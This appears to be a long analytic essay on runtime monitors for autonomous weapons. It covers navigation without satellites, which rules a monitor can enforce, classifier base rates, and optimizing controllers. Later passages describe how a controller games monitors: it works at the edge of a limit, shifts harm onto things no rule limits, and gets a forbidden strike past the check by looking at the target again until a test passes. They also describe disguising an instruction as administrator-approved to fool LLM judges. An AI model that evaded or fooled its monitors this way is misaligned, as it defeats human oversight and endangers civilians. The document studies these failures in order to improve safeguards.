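The fullest count comes from Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, who reported that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Six fell on Estonian territory, one of them after hitting the chimney of a power plant. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed drones through the country, and Herem saw no reason to doubt it, because thousands of drones had flown against nearby targets in the same period. If "thousands" means at least two thousand, fewer than 2% strayed into Estonia. The true number of entries may be somewhat higher, since Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

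Nobody has established the cause in most of these cases. Herem listed mistakes in programming the routes, technical faults, and Russian air defences, including electronic interference. Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach* describes an overnight incursion in which some drones flew straight and others did not, which suggested that Russian countermeasures had misdirected them. Whether a geofence would have helped depends on the cause. An independent monitor that stored the Estonian border would have caught a badly programmed route, but not a spoofed position if it relied on the same satellite signals as the autopilot. If gunfire had damaged the controls, the monitor could have ended the flight but not steered the drone home.

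### Navigating without satellites

Engineers reply that a monitor should not depend on satellites. Young and colleagues reached the same conclusion about civilian drones, because buildings can block or reflect satellite signals even when nobody is jamming them. They gave Safeguard another source of position data, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. That works on a campus, but an army is unlikely to be able to install transmitters behind enemy lines, and an enemy could jam those too.

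Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. The weapon measures its own accelerations and turns, and uses them to calculate how far it has moved from a known starting point. Small errors add up, so the estimate drifts. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) uses recorded flights near Ottawa, in which the aircraft's inertial system was already between 92 and 2,203 metres off when the test periods began.

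Matching the surroundings against a map can correct this drift. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field, which are stable and very hard to fake. On a 365-kilometre flight in Australia, a high-grade inertial system with an airspeed sensor ended up 19.3 kilometres off, while the magnetic system was off by 515 metres. The best result was an error of 22 metres, against 319 for inertial navigation, but in that run both systems also received accurate three-dimensional velocity data. The group expects to have only airspeed readings when satellites are unavailable, so the 515 metres is the better guide to a weapon under jamming. The group works for Q-CTRL, which makes the system, and notes that it still has to test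 it over water and in the violent manoeuvres of military aircraft.

Cameras and laser scanners can do much better over short distances. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the drone that won a German competition to fly a 9-kilometre course below 25 metres without satellite navigation. The drone scanned nearby trees and buildings with a laser and matched their outlines to a height map. In competition flights of around a kilometre, its typical error was about 11 metres or less, compared with up to 53 metres for camera and motion sensors alone. Only three of the nine teams flew autonomously for more than 100 metres.

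A fence needs a margin for the worst error, and these figures are averages. If errors follow a bell curve in both directions and their root mean square is 11 metres, the drone will be more than 22 metres off about 2% of the time and more than about 41 metres off one time in a million. Matching can also fail less predictably when two places look alike. Werner and colleagues' software often found several possible positions, and they had it choose the one with the most support.

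A monitor with two independent position estimates can check them against each other. If the satellite estimate should be within *e*₁ of the truth and the map-matching estimate within *e*₂, but the two are more than *e*₁ + *e*₂ apart, at least one has exceeded its error bound and the weapon can stop attacking. A spoofer can still shift the satellite estimate by a smaller amount without being detected. The monitor can allow for that by using only the map-matching estimate to check the weapon's position against the fence, with a margin of *e*₂.

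How much of a zone is lost to the safety margin depends on the zone's size. With a margin of 500 metres, a square of sea 20 kilometres across keeps 90% of its area. The trench zone is only 500 metres wide and would disappear, so the weapon could never fire. Inertial navigation alone is worse. If the error grows steadily at the 5.3% of distance flown that Muradoğlu and colleagues measured, a weapon could no longer confirm that it was inside the trench zone after less than 5 kilometres of flight. A laser-scanning drone with a margin of 41 metres could work there, but only near trees or buildings and within its short range. Werner and colleagues deliberately tested its recovery from starting errors of up to 32 metres, so it could not simply take over from a magnetic system that was 500 metres off.

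Large zones are easier to enforce when jamming degrades navigation, but harder to keep clear of civilians. At sea, a commander can often set a zone that is both large and clear of civilians. On land, widening the zone to allow for poor navigation may mean including a nearby village.

Weapons that navigate by camera avoid part of this problem. The Zaporizhzhia drone could use stored terrain images to follow landmarks whatever happened to the satellite signals. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports the first confirmed interception of an autonomous Molniya, which Ukraine shot down in July because it had no radio link to jam. Russia's V2U can also fly where signals are denied, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Camera navigation fails in bad weather and over featureless ground such as desert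 or open sea. Where it works, it could keep a fence in place through heavy jamming, but it also lets an army send a weapon far beyond the reach of anyone who could call it back.

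## Whether a machine can check the laws of war

A geofence monitor needs only a position and a clock. Checking the laws of war is harder because a monitor must determine, for example, whether the man beside a truck is a soldier and whether destroying the truck is worth the lives of the people near it. Premise 1 of the argument for constraint layers requires someone to write such questions as conditions a machine can test, and Premise 2 requires the machine to get the answers right. The first requirement can be met without the second, because a well-formed rule can depend on a fact that no sensor supplies.

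### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a computer program one step at a time and halt it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation becomes definite at a particular moment. Despite the name, the rule need not concern anyone's safety. Let *σ* be a run of the system, written as a series of steps, and *σ*[..*i*] its first *i* steps. A rule is a safety property if, for every run *σ* that breaks it,

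there is a step *i* such that every run beginning with *σ*[..*i*] also breaks it.

Schneider's example bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read one, and it halts the program at the first attempt to send afterwards. A ban on firing after a ceasefire begins has the same form. A duty to help the wounded eventually has a different form, because help may still come however long they wait, so no step definitely breaks the rule.

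Schneider also points out that a monitor can enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, though it will stop some acceptable runs. This is useful to a weapons designer because the monitor doesn't have to match the law exactly. For example, it could permit attacks only on warships in open sea with no other vessel within 10 kilometres. Rules are also easy to combine. If one monitor enforces a geofence and another enforces a ceasefire, the weapon obeys both.

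In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker considered monitors more powerful than those in earlier work, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions, let the program carry on as if they had happened, and release them all once the series turns out to be legitimate. It can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as requiring a confirmation for every payment.

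A weapon might use this power when two strikes make sense only together. Suppose an army can cross a river by either of two bridges, so destroying one gains almost nothing unless the other is destroyed too. The monitor could hold the first launch until the planner proposes the second, then release both. But if the second missile fails, nobody can take back the first. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email while it waits to see what the program does with the reply. Ray (2026) proves more generally in *What Can Be Enforced?* that, for software agents whose actions are irreversible, a monitor that can substitute other actions can enforce no more kinds of rules than one that can only block, although it may leave the agent more useful.

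Replacing wrong commands is still useful for controlling machinery. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* applies a version of Ligatti's monitors to networks of controllers that an attacker may have corrupted. The monitors suppress or correct wrong commands, and issue commands themselves when a controller fails to do so properly. This works when the specification defines the right command, but a ban on unlawful attacks does not define one.

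*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds another refinement, which matters more for weapons, by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failed attempt, because it can refuse the login even though it can't prevent the failure. But it can't enforce a rule that every request must get a delivery within three minutes, because it can't stop the clock if no delivery comes.

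Likewise, a monitor can make a weapon hold fire for ten minutes after the enemy raises a white flag, but it cannot ensure that the port battery destroys every incoming missile within 24 seconds of detecting it. This is the theoretical reason the obligation to protect the ferry terminal caused so much trouble, while the prohibitions alone did not.

The theory therefore supports the defenders of constraint layers on the question of form. International humanitarian law requires "each attack" to meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) puts it, and a launch happens at a definite time and can be prevented by a monitor. But the monitor also has to compute whether a particular launch is forbidden. Ray distinguishes rules about facts that software can look up, such as a daily cap on payments, from rules that depend on a fallible judge, such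 as a ban on emailing personal information to strangers. A monitor can enforce the cap exactly, but how well it enforces the email ban depends on how well the judge recognises personal information.

### Distinction

"Never attack a civilian object" has the form that Schneider's theorem requires, but the rule is hard to check because civilian status often depends on facts that are not visible. If an army is using an ordinary lorry to carry ammunition, the only evidence may be a delivery order in an office fifty kilometres away. Similarly, the law permits an attack on a sleeping soldier but protects one who is unconscious from wounds, and a thermal camera may show the same warm, still shape in both cases.

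A designer therefore has to use something visible as a proxy. For example, the monitor might accept any tracked vehicle with a gun as a target if it is within 3 kilometres of the front. This condition is easy to test and would usually be right. But it would also permit an attack on a tank whose crew is climbing out with their hands up, and block an attack on a car carrying an enemy general.

Distance is an equally rough proxy for the protection of hospitals. A 500-metre stay-out zone around a hospital blocks a shot at a mortar firing from 400 metres away, which might be lawful, and does not protect an ambulance 600 metres away. The army loses an opportunity if the shot is blocked, but a patient could die if the ambulance is hit. A designer who takes the law seriously will therefore enlarge the zone and add a separate check for ambulances, although each addition makes the rule less useful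 as well as safer.

For some targets, the proxy nearly matches the legal category. A submerged submarine or a missile in flight is almost never civilian, and a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles can usually be identified by its signal. The monitor then has to identify a type of machine. It still has to deal with imitation, such as the hospital ship in the naval scenario that emits a warship's signals.

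### Proportionality

The proportionality rule also applies at a definite moment, when the attacker decides to launch. To turn it into a test, a designer needs the expected civilian harm *H* and the expected military advantage *M*. The monitor would block the attack if

*H* > *k*(*M*),

where *k*(*M*) is the greatest harm that would not be excessive for an advantage of *M*.

Estimating *H* is hard, but it is a recognisable engineering problem that depends on how many people are near the target, what shelters them and how far the blast reaches. *M* depends on the wider military situation, which the weapon's sensors may not show. Suppose a drone's camera shows a bridge with six civilians nearby. At nine o'clock an enemy brigade is about to cross, and destroying the bridge would save a town. By noon the brigade has crossed somewhere else and destroying the bridge would achieve nothing, but the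 camera still shows the same bridge and the same six people. A monitor that works from the image alone must give the same result both times, so it will either block a strike at nine that may be lawful or permit one at noon that is not.

The function *k* is also missing, because the law sets no threshold and two conscientious commanders with the same information could disagree about the bridge. Arkin's governor fills both gaps with a table of necessity ratings. Other designs could use a single cap, such as a ban on any attack expected to kill more than five civilians.

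A cap on civilian deaths is useful because it stops the worst attacks and a commander can understand it. But it omits the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage that the proportionality rule requires. With a cap of five, the monitor would permit an attack that kills four civilians to destroy an empty truck, and block one that kills six to stop a rocket launcher about to fire at a crowded station. Lowering the cap to three would block the first attack, but it would also block more attacks like the second.

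A commander can partly fix this by setting a separate cap for each target and stating the assumptions behind it. For the bridge, the order might permit up to six expected deaths, but only while the brigade is on the east bank and only until eleven o'clock. The monitor would then check a head count, a reconnaissance report and the time. A person still judges what the bridge is worth, and the machine does not act once that judgement is out of date. This doesn't work for a planner that picks its own targets, because no commander has assessed them.

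### Precautions

The duty to take precautions is the one a monitor is least able to check, because whether a commander chose the right weapon and time depends on which other weapons and times were feasible. Schneider's monitors, by definition, use only the steps of the actual run and have no information about alternative runs. He notes that such information would make a monitor more powerful.

Arkin's governor can consider a few alternatives, because it searches a list of weapons and release points. But the list doesn't include waiting until the street empties, sending a scout to look through the window, or asking a nearby infantry battalion to attack with rifles instead.

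Monitors usually approximate the legal test with a checklist. The monitor might require two separate looks at the target, a warning at least ten minutes before the attack, and the smallest weapon that would work. An attack beside a school at 14:55 could pass all three checks even though the pupils leave at 15:00 and the target would still be there at 16:00. The checklist can also be too strict, since a monitor that always required a warning would rule out every lawful surprise attack.

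Some precautions translate well into rules a machine can check. A monitor can block a weapon from firing if the last look at the target is more than two minutes old, or if the weapon hasn't checked the list of protected sites since the list was last updated. Both checks rely on the weapon's own records, and a machine may well do them more reliably than a tired crew.

### How many flagged objects are lawful targets

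As in the trench and town examples, the probability that a flagged vehicle is a lawful target depends on how common lawful targets are in the area. Suppose an area has 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military, and the classifier from the geofence example flags 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones. On average, it flags 19 military vehicles and 19.6 civilian ones, so only about 49% of the flagged vehicles are lawful targets.

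With 200 military vehicles among the 1,000, the same classifier flags 190 of them and 16 civilian ones, and the lawful share rises to 92%. In general, if *π* is the share of vehicles that are military, *t* the rate at which the classifier flags military vehicles and *f* the rate at which it flags civilian ones, then

lawful share = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

A manufacturer can measure *t* and *f* on a test range, but *π* depends on where and when the weapon is used, and it falls as the weapon destroys its targets. Suppose the weapon destroys 180 of the 200 military vehicles in its first week, while 800 civilian vehicles continue to pass through each day. The next day it will flag 19 military vehicles and 16 civilian ones, so the share of flagged vehicles that are lawful targets will have dropped from 92% to 54% with no fault in the software. A weapon with standing authority for thirty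 days could therefore start within acceptable limits and end far outside them.

Designers can solve part of this problem by making the classifier more cautious, because an attacker can usually accept missing some targets. If a higher threshold flags only half of the military vehicles but just 0.1% of the civilian ones, then in the area with 20 military vehicles it flags 10 of them and about one civilian vehicle, which raises the lawful share to 91%. This works only if the classifier assigns low confidence to its mistakes. If farmers drive the same model of truck as the army, a higher threshold will remove both groups' trucks or neither.

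To flag 95% of the military vehicles and have 99% of all flagged vehicles be lawful targets, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 5,100. To be 95% confident of that rate, testers would need to run it on about 15,000 civilian vehicles without a single error. The test vehicles would also have to resemble those in the war zone and appear in the same weather, smoke and camouflage.

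### A monitor that shares the controller's sensors

A second check could remove many of these errors, but how many depends on where it gets its information. Suppose a monitor examines each vehicle that the controller flags in the area with 20 military vehicles, and that it passes 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones when its errors are independent of the controller's. It would pass a much larger share of the civilian vehicles if some of the false flags came from something in the image that misleads both systems.

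| Monitor | Military vehicles passed | Civilian vehicles passed | Lawful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same errors as the controller | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| Shares half of the controller's false flags | 18.1 | 10.0 | 64% |
| Makes independent errors | 18.1 | 0.4 | 98% |

Ray gives the underlying theorem, from classical statistics. As long as blocking doesn't change what the controller proposes next, the available information sets the lowest possible rate of false blocks for each rate of missed violations. No combination of programs using the same information can do better. A monitor that uses the controller's camera can therefore correct errors made by bad software, but it cannot recover a detail the camera never recorded.

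More sensors can help a great deal. A simple independent check might have saved the 290 people killed when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Fleischman recounts in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons* that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian signal while the ship's combat system seemed to show a fighter descending to attack. Fleischman attributes the error partly to a software fault, in which the system reused a label that had recently belonged to a friendly fighter coming in to land. A monitor that read the altitude and civilian signal directly, without using the label, could have blocked the launch.

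That check would have worked because an instrument can measure climbing and transmitting. But even if a radar and a thermal camera make independent errors about the shape of a lorry, both may fail to show what is under the tarpaulin.

### Experiments on monitoring learned perception

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration that is a good example of monitoring at its best. Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, had a neural network steer an aircraft along a runway, using camera images to estimate its distance from the centre line. They deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then tested it at four in the afternoon.

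Three monitors estimated the same distance by other means. One used satellite navigation, one looked for the painted line with conventional image processing, and one added up the aircraft's measured accelerations. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and another component ordered the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) reports that the monitors intervened when the network went wrong and that the design kept the system safe.

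The result is encouraging because the monitors protected the aircraft from an error in perception, whereas most run-time assurance protects against bad commands. But the distance from a painted line is a physical quantity that several instruments can measure. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can build monitors that are easier to verify than the network they check. They can for a taxiing aircraft, but a weapon has no instrument comparable to satellite navigation for determining whether a person is a combatant.

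The demonstration also included a monitor that checked whether the camera image resembled the training data, which helped the aircraft resume normal speed after an intervention. A weapon could use such a monitor to hold fire when snow or smoke makes the scene unfamiliar. It would help less with a civilian truck that looks exactly like the military trucks in the training data.

Other work on run-time assurance relies on equally measurable facts. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, built monitors for delivery robots that check the battery level, the boundary of the permitted area and the risk of collision, and they suggest that a fallback controller could use only reliable sensors. The more rigorous *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people, with machine-checked proofs that the monitor always follows its safety policy and always picks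 the least restrictive action the policy permits. But the proofs take the system's risk assessment as given, so if the system rates a dangerous situation as safe, the monitor will apply the policy for safe situations.

There is much less evidence on whether machines can recognise lawful targets. The *REBAR* tests suggest that recognising military objects may now be less of an obstacle than sparing the people near them. The accounts of autonomous attacks at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia give no error rates.

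Ray's experiments with language models show that limiting how many malicious instructions a fallible judge misses can mean blocking most legitimate ones. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which were malicious. The only threshold that guaranteed a judge would miss no more than 5% of malicious instructions was one that blocked everything. With the limit raised to 10%, one of the better judges still blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

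The first result is partly due to the small sample. Ray calibrated each judge on half of the data, which contained only 17 or 18 malicious examples. The method needs at least 19 to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Weapons designers would face the same problem with rare events. If they have only 17 good recordings of soldiers surrendering to a drone, this method cannot certify that the monitor will recognise 95% of surrenders.

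Ray also tested disguising an instruction with a short phrase that made it look as if an administrator had approved it. The phrase raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. Text is easier to alter than a tank, but armies have practiced disguising equipment for centuries.

### Objections to the whole project

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was Arkin's best-known opponent. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) and related papers, he argued that robots could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that the law gave programmers no usable definition of a civilian, since the first Additional Protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. He also distinguished the easy proportionality problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do the least collateral damage from the hard one of deciding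 whether the attack is worth that damage.

Image recognition has improved greatly since 2010, which weakens the part of this objection about sensors. The part about definitions is almost as strong as it was, because a better camera shows the six people by the bridge more clearly but doesn't show the bridge's military value.

Drawing on other philosophers, Fleischman argues more broadly that a formal system for moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant rule and every relevant aspect of the situation. He considers combat too fluid for that, so he concludes that an ethical governor is impossible and that computer scientists should condemn attempts to build one.

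This argument proves less than Fleischman intends. A governor that reproduced all of moral reasoning may well be impossible, but a monitor can enforce the law by enforcing a stricter rule, which may depend on only a few facts. The warship rule, for example, does not require a complete description of the battle. Fleischman's argument is much stronger against a weapon meant to operate anywhere an army fights, because simple, strict rules would block most of the attacks its owners want.

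### Comparing machines with soldiers

George Lucas (2013) thinks the language of ethics has confused the debate. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical", he writes in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*. He wants them to be safe and reliable, and to comply with the law at least as well as people doing similar tasks in similar circumstances, a standard he calls the "Arkin test".

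The test is sensible, because it would be odd to reject a weapon for making mistakes that soldiers make more often. It also turns an argument about machine morality into a question that data could in principle answer. But if soldiers wrongly attacked in 2% of cases and the machine in 1%, testers would need to collect about 2,300 comparable decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

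The test also depends heavily on what counts as "similar circumstances." A classifier could beat soldiers at identifying tanks in a desert but do worse than they do in a town, where soldiers can use context, such as a market or a funeral. Passing in one place would not justify use in the other. Every copy of the same software can also misread a new type of tractor at the same time, whereas one soldier may not repeat another's mistake.

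### Leaving judgement to commanders

Another reply is that the machine need not make legal judgements. The commander decides what the target is worth and which risks are acceptable, lawyers review the weapon, and the monitor only checks that the facts still match the plan. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) rates stronger legal reviews of weapons as the easiest safeguard to achieve. It rates ensuring that operators use autonomous systems with an ethical mindset as harder but still achievable.

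This division of labour fits the law, which places the duties on people. It works well when the commander has particular targets in mind and the attack follows soon after. The more the machine chooses for itself, the less the commander has assessed. For example, a commander who orders a port kept open for a month has not thereby judged how many deaths would be acceptable for each truck or launcher the planner will find.

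A weapon could refer doubtful cases back to the commander if it still had a radio link, but it would need to recognise which cases are doubtful. Some doubt is easy to detect, as when two sensors disagree or the image is unfamiliar. But the weapon would not refer a case in which its classifier mistook a farmer's truck for a launcher with 99% confidence.

### Refusing only the clearest violations

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, propose a more modest "minimally-just" weapon that will not attack what the law plainly protects, such as a person who is surrendering or a vehicle marked with a red cross. It does not assess whether an attack is otherwise right. A commander orders the attack in the ordinary way, and the monitor gives the people targeted one more chance of being spared.

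Software can check some rules of this kind even when a violation is spread over several steps. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that help military staff plan medical evacuations. In its example, an agent requests an aircraft to fly under the protective medical emblem, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo list and then orders the crossing. Each step looks acceptable by itself. The monitor combines the route, the order of events and the wording of the cargo list, and blocks the crossing because an aircraft carrying ammunition may not display the emblem.

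Whether this misuse amounts to perfidy, the crime of betraying an enemy's trust in legal protection, depends on intent. Kekatos and colleagues accept that a monitor cannot establish intent, so theirs relies only on objective facts. It can also return an uncertain verdict, so that a component's guess cannot produce a definite refusal. In simulation, the combined checks stopped every attempted violation without a false alarm, while each single check and each pair missed a substantial share. But the agent worked with messages and cargo lists, and the protection failed when someone could forge them. A drone would have a much harder task, such as recognising a faded red cross on a muddy roof.

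Minimal refusal is attractive because wrongly refusing to fire does the attacker little harm. If the monitor mistakenly detects a red cross, the army loses a shot but can often use another weapon. The enemy may unlawfully paint red crosses on its launchers, but the attacker is then usually no worse off than if the launchers had been well hidden.

This kind of monitor departs from the law in the opposite direction to the warship rule, because it permits everything except clear violations. It therefore can't keep a weapon within the law by itself. In the area with 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, suppose that 30 of the civilian vehicles carry a protective emblem and the monitor recognises 90% of the emblems. The controller would wrongly flag 19.6 civilian vehicles on average, of which 0.6 would have an emblem. The monitor would block attacks on nearly all of those, and the lawful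 share of the remaining targets would rise from 49.2% to 49.9%.

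## How an optimizing controller behaves behind a constraint layer

Even a monitor that recognised every red cross and every surrendering soldier would leave the controller to choose among the permitted actions. Premise 4 of the argument for constraint layers is that a controller making this choice to maximise its score cannot defeat the purpose of the limits while obeying them.

The controller's search can cause problems in three ways. The controller tends to operate at the edge of what the limits allow, it can shift harm onto things no limit covers, and it can influence the evidence the monitor relies on. Engineers have a good solution to the first problem and a partial solution to the third, but the second is much harder to solve.

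### Pressure on a limit

How hard a search pushes against a limit depends on what the controller would gain if somebody loosened that limit slightly. Economists call this gain the shadow price of a limit, and here it will be called pressure. Suppose somebody relaxes limit *i* from *gᵢ(x, a)* ≤ 0 to *gᵢ(x, a)* ≤ *ε*, and let *V(ε)* be the highest score the controller can then reach. The pressure on the limit is

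*λᵢ* = d*V*/d*ε* at *ε* = 0.

If the best permitted action lies inside the limit, loosening the limit changes nothing and the pressure is zero. The pressure can therefore be positive only when the best permitted action lies exactly on the limit.

For example, an armed drone might score one point for each target it destroys and be allowed to attack only within a radius *r* of some point. If there are 0.1 targets per square kilometre, the circle contains 0.1*πr*² targets, and the pressure on the radius, meaning the rate at which the available score rises with *r*, is 0.2*πr*. At a radius of 5 kilometres, the circle contains about 8 targets and each extra kilometre adds roughly 3. At 20 kilometres, it contains about 126 and each extra kilometre adds roughly 13. Widening the zone therefore increases the pressure to widen it further.

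This assumes that the drone has enough missiles for every target. If it carries only four and all targets count the same, it already has more targets than it can hit, so the pressure on the radius falls to about zero and the pressure on the number of missiles is one target per missile. A designer can therefore take pressure off a hard-to-enforce limit, such as a boundary in an area with heavy jamming, by adding an easy-to-enforce one, such as a small magazine.

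### Working at the edge

Small errors matter more when the controller operates close to the limit. Suppose the drone's position estimate has a standard error of 20 metres and the monitor allows no safety margin. If the drone attacked random points in its 5-kilometre circle, about one attack in 300 would land outside the true boundary. If a planner always attacked at the edge of the area the monitor allows, about half would. With a 60-metre margin, about one in 700 would. Tests with a controller that seldom goes near the boundary could therefore make a poor monitor look good.

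If the safe set is sound, the Simplex guarantee holds whatever commands an optimizing controller proposes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a constraint layer also need not reduce performance. The proof uses a "perfect" filter, which allows every action that keeps the system in its largest safe set and replaces every other action with one that does. It assumes that such a filter exists, that training starts inside the safe set, that the environment's rules stay the same over time and that rewards are bounded.

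Under those assumptions, a learning agent never leaves the safe set, even during training. If its score is within *ε* of the best achievable behind the filter, it is also within *ε* of the best achievable by any safe behaviour, because the filter leaves every safe action unchanged and the agent can therefore carry out any safe strategy.

Oh and colleagues tested safety filters on a simulated car trained to maximize a score. In one task, the car earns points for driving fast near a circle inside a square wall, so pursuing a higher score makes it more likely to hit the wall. One filter simulated a fallback that brings the car to a stop. Cars trained with it had no violations in five training runs and scored higher than cars trained without a filter. A second filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods without a filter.

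This is the best result available to defenders of constraint layers, because it removes a common excuse for leaving the layer out. But it also describes a situation critics fear, in which an agent behind a perfect filter is as good at raising its score as any safe agent could be. If the score leaves out something people care about, the filter does nothing to weaken the agent's search for a higher score. The result also assumes unchanging rules, which fits war poorly because the enemy adapts.

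### Harm that no limit mentions

A planner defending a port can obey its wreckage limit at each launch and still intercept every raid over the same poor district. A commander can add a limit for that district, but stricter limits can make the planner rely more on something that nobody has limited.

Suppose 40 drones attack the port each night. The planner can shoot them down or jam them, and an hour of jamming stops five drones but blocks six emergency calls in the city. With the wreckage limit at 10 people, interceptors can stop 30 drones, so the planner spends two hours jamming the other 10, which blocks 12 calls. If the commander tightens the limit to five people, interceptors can stop only 20 drones, and the planner jams for four hours. That blocks 24 calls, twice as many as before, and the constraint layer doesn't record blocked calls.

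*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves when this kind of omission is disastrous. It models a state of the world *s* as a list of attributes that people care about, with value *U(s)* to them. A state is feasible if *C(s)* ≤ 0, where *C* represents the resources it uses, and each attribute *i* is at or above a floor *bᵢ*. Both *U* and *C* are continuous and increase with every attribute, so more of any attribute is better but uses more resources. A machine maximizes a score that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.

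Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its score will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower one of those attributes a little, use the freed resources to raise one that is in the score, and get a higher score.

A final state like that isn't necessarily bad, so the second theorem adds a condition. For every level of value *u*, the set of states with *C(s)* ≤ 0 and *U(s)* ≥ *u* must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result must be either impossible or worse than *u*. This condition holds if and only if, for every such score, every attribute missing from it and every *u*, however low, a low enough floor on that attribute ensures that maximizing the score eventually brings the true value down to *u* or below.

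The limits in a constraint layer act as floors in this model. For example, a rule that the planner may block at most five emergency calls a night raises the floor for emergency services, and the planner will then degrade them to that limit but no further. This partly supports defenders of constraint layers, since a sensible limit on everything people care about would prevent the disaster, but a single forgotten attribute with a low enough floor is enough to cause it.

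The theorem does not prove that maximizing an incomplete score always does harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The true value is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A machine that maximizes only happiness ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both attributes started at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both started at 2, because beauty could then lose only 2 before reaching zero.

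Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. He suggests another condition, Actual Balance, which allows such a limit. It holds if some attribute missing from the score is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that if the machine settles on a final state, people will be worse off than when it started. The emergency services probably meet the condition, because a commander might accept some blocked calls to keep the port open, but not a city where nobody can call an ambulance.

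Both results describe long-run behavior, and neither shows how fast the damage occurs. A planner with six hours of authority may do little of this damage, while one with thirty days has more time to find and exploit whatever the limits don't cover.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also look for remedies. They define the sensitivity of attribute *i* as

(∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*),

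which is roughly how much value people would gain from spending a little more on that attribute. Sensitivity resembles pressure, except that it measures what people value instead of the controller's score.

Suppose the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often a person can give it a new score. If each new score covers the currently most sensitive attributes, every step improves the outcome until the sensitivities are equal. If the machine can also hold all other attributes constant, the person can have it repeatedly trade the least sensitive attribute against the most sensitive one. With suitably curved *U* and *C*, this leads to the best feasible state.

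Neth points out that the person would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, but a score is usually incomplete because nobody can do this. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping the machine when things seem to be getting worse and then trying to write a better score. The person would then need only a sense of whether things are improving.

A commander could do something similar by reviewing the planner's work every morning. If anyone asked the emergency services, the commander would learn of the rise from 12 blocked calls to 24 after one night instead of thirty, and could add a limit. This is a good argument for short periods of authority. But the review would come too late for anyone who died because an ambulance never came, and a weapon can do a great deal of damage in one night, so the assumption that the machine changes the world slowly is doubtful for weapons.

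### Looking again until the test passes

A planner can also get a forbidden attack past the monitor by collecting more evidence. Suppose each look at a civilian has a 2% chance of passing the target test. If a drone circles and looks 20 times, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one look passes is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

A failed look uses a little fuel and a passed one allows a shot that raises the score, so looking again is often the best permitted action, even for a planner with no concept of deceiving the monitor. If the same feature misled the camera every time, the chance of a false pass would still be only 2% after 20 looks. But a planner that flies to a new angle after each failure makes the errors more independent, which raises that chance. Ray's theorem about the lowest possible error rates assumes that blocking doesn't change what the controller proposes next,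 which isn't true of this planner.

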